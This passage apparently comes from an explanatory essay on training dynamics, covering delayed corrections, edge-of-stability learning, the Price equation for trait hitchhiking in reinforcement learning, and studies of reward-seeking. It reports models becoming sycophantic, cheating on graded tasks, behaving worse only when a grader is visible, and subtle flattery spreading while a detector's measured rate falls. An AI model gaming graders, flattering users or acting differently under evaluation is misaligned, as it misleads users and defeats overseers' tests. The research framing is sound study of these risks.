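These objections show that feedback moves much of the difficulty from specifying the intended behaviour to measuring deviations from it. Feedback can keep successive models only about as close to that behaviour as the tests can detect. The objections do not make it better to aim for a perfect first model, because that plan requires the same measurements to check the model and leaves no chance to fix later errors.

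### Corrections that arrive a round late

Accurate measurements can still cause instability if they arrive late. In a toy model, let eₜ be the deviation after round t, and suppose that nothing changes it except the developers' corrections. If they correct a fraction k of the current deviation, then

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)eₜ

which shrinks to zero for any k between 0 and 2. If the test results take a round to arrive, they correct last round's deviation instead:

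eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − keₜ₋₁

By the same calculation as for momentum, the deviation oscillates when k is above ¼, and the size of the swings is multiplied by √k each round. The deviation therefore dies out only if k is between 0 and 1. The table starts from a deviation of 1. In the delayed cases, the first round has no correction because no results have arrived yet.

| Round | k = 1, current | k = 1, delayed | k = 1.2, current | k = 1.2, delayed |
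|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.01 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0.00 | −1.16 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.91 |

Correcting the whole deviation at once is ideal when measurements are current, but with a one-round delay it produces an endless oscillation, because the developers keep correcting a fault they have already fixed. Longer delays require smaller corrections, and the limit on k falls to 0.62 with a delay of two rounds and 0.28 with five.

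Gentle corrections may be too weak if the deviation grows by itself. Suppose each round would multiply it by g without correction. If the measurements are current, some correction strength k works for any g. If they are one round old, k must be above g − 1 to outpace the growth but below 1 to avoid growing oscillations. If g is 2, so that the deviation would double every round, no such k exists. Developers would then have to pause until the results arrive, or predict the current deviation from the old measurement and their own recent corrections, which requires knowing how fast the deviation grows.

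## Behaviour that changes while training looks stable

Developers mostly monitor the loss during training and, in reinforcement learning, the reward. Both are averages, so either can improve while the model gets slightly better at most tasks and much worse at a few. Many different models can therefore have the same smooth curve, and the step size, the data and the reward all influence which one a run produces.

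### Step size and what a network learns

In the first section, the step size determined which of several equally good solutions gradient descent could settle at. *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes a task on which the step size also determines how well the network predicts. Each input was a list of 200 numbers. All of them contained random noise with a typical size of 1, and one, at a random position, also contained a signal of 3 or −3. The network had to give the sign of the signal.

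A good network for this task responds only to large numbers. Its neurons output x + b when that is positive and zero otherwise, so b, the bias, has to become negative. With b = −2, for example, a neuron responds only when x is above 2, which excludes about 98% of the noise. Ahn and colleagues call such units threshold neurons.

Each run started with b at zero and trained with full batches on 300 examples. The runs were compared at equal values of the step size times the number of updates, so that larger steps did not simply amount to more training. With step sizes below about 0.0006, b barely moved, but with larger steps it became clearly negative and accuracy on new inputs improved. In these larger-step runs the loss fell unevenly, and the network was at the edge of stability when b was falling fastest.

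The critical step size follows from the classical limit. The noise adds about A × g(b) to the network's output. Here A is the sum of the network's two output weights times the input length d = 200, and g(b) is the average output of a neuron that receives only noise. This contribution is the same for both labels, so the best value of A is zero. The loss has curvature g(b)²/4 along A, and gradient descent moves A with an effective step size of 2d²η. At b = 0, g(b)² is 1/(2π), so the curvature times the effective step size reaches 2 at

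η = 8π/d² ≈ 0.00063

Below this value, A settles while b is still close to zero. Above it, A oscillates, and the oscillation pushes b down until g(b) is small enough for A to settle. At η = 0.0025, A can settle only once b is below about −0.49. The same kind of self-stabilisation lowers sharpness in larger networks.

Ahn and colleagues proved the result for a simplified model that approximates the early part of training. They also saw biases fall while the loss moved unevenly in a standard image network, but the proof does not cover that network. On their task, a small step size makes the loss curve smoother but produces a worse network.

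The edge of stability can also change which examples a network learns first. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They followed four groups of 50 images: typical ones, ambiguous ones, distorted ones pushed far away from the other class, and typical ones with the wrong label. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they split the run into two copies, one that kept its step size and stayed at the edge, and one that halved its step size and left the edge.

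At equal values of the step size times the number of updates, the copy at the edge had learned more about the distorted and mislabelled images. The other copy had learned more about the typical and ambiguous ones. The central flow's pull towards lower sharpness suggests why. At the edge it equals −η(α/β)∇S, where α is again the strength of progressive sharpening and β the squared length of ∇S. For a group of examples with loss ℓ, this pull changes ℓ by about

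−η(α/β)∇ℓ·∇S

per update. A group therefore benefits if its loss falls in the same directions as the sharpness, and loses if its loss rises in those directions.

Two experiments support this account. When Kwag and colleagues moved the distorted images the same distance but in random directions, the images' gradients no longer pointed the same way and their advantage largely disappeared. With cross-entropy, the gradients of confidently classified images shrink towards zero, and only the mislabelled images still benefited from the edge. So a group benefits only if its gradients point in a consistent direction and do not fade during training.

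The practical effects are less certain. On cats and dogs, the ambiguous images benefited instead, and the copy at the edge also classified ambiguous test images better after small adversarial changes. The ranking reversed when the researchers made the distorted images more extreme. These robustness results come from a single random seed, the basic effect weakened as the number of classes grew, and all the main experiments used full batches and small networks. Still, the experiments show that two runs can make similar overall progress while learning different parts of the data, and one of the parts that benefited consisted of mislabelled examples.

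### Benchmark scores that fell without a loss spike

*K2-Horizon* reports that the benchmark scores of its 3.7B language model dropped suddenly without a loss spike. The drop occurred 20,000 updates into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more carefully selected data. The score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 15. By the next checkpoint that the developers evaluated, both scores were higher than before the drop.

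The 375B model had smaller drops of this kind late in mid-training, on a reasoning test and a programming test. The scores also recovered by the next checkpoint, with no noticeable change in the loss.

*K2-Horizon* gives no cause. The model may have briefly lost some ability, or kept it but started writing answers in a form the scoring program did not recognise. In either case, the loss would be a poor guide because it averages over every token. Suppose one token in 1,000 determines whether an answer counts as correct, and its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The loss on that token rises by 0.41, but the average loss rises by only 0.0004. A change of this size would be invisible in the first stage of mid-training, when the 375B model's loss fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

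Testing the low-scoring checkpoint with several answer formats would help distinguish these explanations. The developers have released many intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders may be able to run this test. Until someone does, the drops show that benchmark scores can change sharply while the loss looks normal, but not that training became unstable.

Pretraining loss is an even weaker guide to abilities that a model acquires later. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared it with scores on an internal index of capabilities in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5, respectively. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, less than o1. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly without changing its pretraining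 loss.

### The Price equation for a policy update

During reinforcement learning, developers can watch the reward instead, but it too can rise smoothly while other behaviour changes. The Price equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970, describes how this happens. Biologists use it to describe how selection and other factors change the average value of a trait in a population (Mann, *The Price Equation Since Price*). *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the equation for a policy update by treating the possible answers as the population.

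Let s(y) score a trait in an answer y, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it does not. The trait's level T is the average score over the answers that the policy gives. An update multiplies the probability of each answer by a ratio

ω(y) = π_new(y)/π_old(y)

The new probabilities still sum to 1, so ω averages 1 under the old policy. The trait's new level is the old policy's average of ωs. Subtracting the old level gives

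ΔT = average(ωs) − average(ω) × average(s) = Cov(ω, s)

The equation is exact for an update of any size. The trait becomes more common if the update tends to favour answers that have it. If the trait is measured inside the network, its score for the same answer can also change as the weights change, and the equation then has a second term, the average of ωΔs, where Δs is the change in score.

The reward enters through the advantage A, the reward minus a baseline. Write the ratio as ω = 1 + cA + ρ, where c is the reweighting step, which sets how strongly the update favours high advantages, and ρ is whatever remains. Then

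ΔT = c Cov(A, s) + Cov(ρ, s)

The first part of the change is proportional to the covariance between the trait and the advantage. The remainder is small if the update only reweights answers and c is small. In a neural network, the remainder can be large because all answers share the same parameters. An update based on mathematics problems also changes answers to medical questions, which received no reward.

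#### From 10% to 90% in 44 updates

Suppose that 10% of answers flatter the user and that the grader always gives these answers 0.1 more reward. Each update multiplies the probability of every answer by eᴬ and rescales the results to sum to 1, which is a reweighting step of 1. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance is T(1 − T) times the difference in advantage, so here it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. The first update therefore raises the share of flattering answers by about 0.9 percentage points.

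Each update multiplies the odds of flattery by e⁰·¹ ≈ 1.105. For the probability of flattery to rise from 10% to 90%, the odds must rise from 1/9 to 9, which takes ln(81)/0.1 ≈ 44 updates.

| Update | Answers with the trait | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 11 | 25% | 0.015 |
| 22 | 50% | 0.040 |
| 33 | 75% | 0.065 |
| 44 | 90% | 0.080 |

The reward rises at every update, and linear stability analysis shows no instability either. When nearly all answers contain flattery, each update multiplies the share without it by about 0.905. A policy that always flatters is therefore a stable fixed point, and the run approaches it without oscillating.

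A rarer trait can seem to appear suddenly. If only 0.01% of answers have it at the start, a test of 1,024 answers has a 90% chance of missing it. With the same advantage, the trait takes 46 updates to reach 1% and another 68 to reach 90%.

These figures assume that the trait keeps its advantage. Suppose instead that the grader rewards only correctness, and that flattering answers happen to be correct 60% of the time and other answers 50% of the time. Flattery again earns 0.1 more reward on average at first, but the same reweighting makes nearly all answers correct within about five updates, after which flattery earns nothing extra. Flattering answers level off at about 11.8% of all answers, which was their share of the correct answers at the start. A trait's average reward at one moment therefore shows whether the trait will initially become more or less common, but not how much it will change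 overall.

### Tests on language models

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if this kind of selection changes its level even though the reward does not target it. They first tested the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, for which they could calculate everything exactly. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. Traits spread if they were more common among good answers and declined if they were more common among bad ones.

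They then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding it only for whether its own answer was correct. Except in one set of runs, each prompt included a user's suggested answer, which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model 512 questions with two different wrong suggestions and calculated how much more often it chose a wrong option when the user suggested it. The score is 1 for a model that always copies the user and 0 for one that ignores the user.

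After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. In the other runs, suggestions had almost no effect by the end. With four options, a random suggestion is correct 25% of the time, so copying became common only where it worked better than guessing. Agreement with the user was not part of the reward, but it was an effective way to earn it, so in this experiment the trait was more a shortcut to reward than a side effect of training.

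The sum of the estimated covariances over training came within 0.033 of the measured change in sycophancy in every condition. Agreement was similar in a test on internal features, where predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Soubki and colleagues ran this test by training a 2-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 20 updates and tracking 15 features. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so that training could not change an answer's score.

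Features that correlated with correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers became weaker. Both kinds levelled off after three to five updates, although accuracy kept improving. The Price equation implies that their covariance with the updates was then close to zero. The initial correlation therefore predicted the direction of change but not its size.

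The close agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the Price equation is an identity that perfect measurements would satisfy whatever caused the change. The tests show that about 1,000 sampled answers per update can give a good estimate for fairly common traits in small models, but not that selection by the reward explains what happens in large ones. Soubki and colleagues describe the method as accounting rather than forecasting, because calculating ω requires the updated model. Freezing the early layers, as they did in the second experiment, may also be impractical in real training.

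A few weeks later, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a related method with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers aim to identify which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of training against the traits. They report that the decomposition held in several kinds of reinforcement learning and in models of different sizes. Like the Price equation, the method is limited because developers have to choose and score a trait before they can explain its growth.

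### Evidence on reward-seeking

These researchers are most concerned about reward-seeking, in which a model acts to satisfy whatever produces its reward instead of doing the intended task. Redwood Research describes a behavioural selection model that gives a reason to expect this. Under this account, training favours a pattern of reasoning to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it reinforced, though how common the pattern was beforehand also matters.

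*Physics of RL* studies this idea in a mathematical toy model and finds that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely. With enough variety, reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate even if it starts out very rare. This is plausible because working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task, while a habit specific to one kind helps only there. But the result depends on the toy model's assumptions and still needs evidence from real training.

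Such evidence is hard to collect because doing the task well and pleasing the grader usually lead to the same answer, so the reward curve doesn't show which the model is doing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two. The researchers took checkpoints from different points in a reinforcement-learning run and trained each one on synthetic documents describing what the model's grader likes and what another authority, such as the users or the law, likes. They could then see whose preferences the model followed and whether this changed during the run. They reported that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking.

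In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. vigji did the work during a course on AI safety research and released the code and all the test results.

Both findings could be correct. Reinforcement learning might produce reward-seeking only when it is long or varied enough, as the toy model suggests, and the runs behind the two studies may have differed in both respects. The measure may also depend on details of the synthetic documents or of the extra training. The original study is good evidence that the effect can occur, and the replication is evidence that it doesn't always. Runs that differed only in the amount or variety of reinforcement learning would be more informative than another comparison between unrelated models.

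#### How far a trained trait spreads

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that reward-seeking can also be confined to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. The model often cheated on graded tasks. On tests of misconduct without grading, it was no worse than the ordinary model, and it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. However, it would do things it otherwise refused to do if the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A safety test without a grader would therefore have missed much of the change.

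In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues had found that a trait can spread much more widely. They trained a model to write insecure code, and it then gave dangerous advice and praised Hitler in conversations unrelated to programming. The two studies used different models and training, so they don't show what determines how far a trait spreads.

Training on good behaviour can also improve behaviour it doesn't directly target. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on desirable traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, into its usual reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks of honesty, reward hacking, health advice and related behaviour. Training only on health conversations improved results on deception and reward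 hacking, and training without any health or science data improved the health results. Adversarial prompts and harmful fine-tuning also had less effect on the model.

This is evidence that reinforcement learning does not inevitably make behaviour worse. But the count of 44 comes from the company's own tests and does not show how large the improvements were, and nine benchmarks did not improve. No answer on subjects absent from training received a reward, so in the Price equation, improvements on those subjects belong to the remainder, Cov(ρ, s), and the covariance with advantage can't predict them.

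OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that a gap in one model's performance between different kinds of work had grown during reinforcement learning.

Final tests alone would not show when such a change began. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company counts signs of misaligned behaviour at successive points in reinforcement learning and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. The company also notes that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Test results can therefore overstate a problem as well as hide one. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

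### Instability or a wrong target

Several of these changes look alike in the logs but need different remedies. The loss of typical images to distorted ones at the edge of stability results from dynamical instability. Halving the step size changes this effect even when the number of updates is doubled to compensate. The collapse of language models through mismatched engines is also a failure of the training process, since making the engines agree prevented it without changing the rewards.

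The spread of flattery in the worked example is successful optimisation of the wrong target. Halving the reweighting step doubles the time to reach 90%, from 44 updates to 88, but the policy ends up in the same place. No step size makes it oscillate, and higher numerical precision would not help. The arithmetic model that copied its users and the model that Ziegler and colleagues trained with a reversed reward are also examples of this. If reinforcement learning makes a model seek reward, that is probably another example, because the behaviour spreads by scoring well on what the developers chose to measure.

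A trait can also change by chance. Each update uses a limited sample of answers, so a trait unrelated to the reward may happen to be more common among the high-reward answers. Repeating the run with other random seeds would help identify this, because chance should push the trait up in some runs and down in others. The K2-Horizon benchmark drops can't yet be attributed to any of these causes.

The direct way to fix a wrong target is to change the reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.2 would turn flattery's advantage of 0.1 into a disadvantage of 0.1, so flattery would decrease instead of increasing.

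That works only if the developers can detect the trait reliably. Suppose their test catches the obvious 40% of flattering answers but misses the subtler 60%. The obvious form now loses 0.1 in reward, while the subtle form still gains 0.1. Over 44 updates, the reward keeps rising and the measured rate of flattery falls from 4% to less than 0.01%, but the true rate rises from 10% to 84%.
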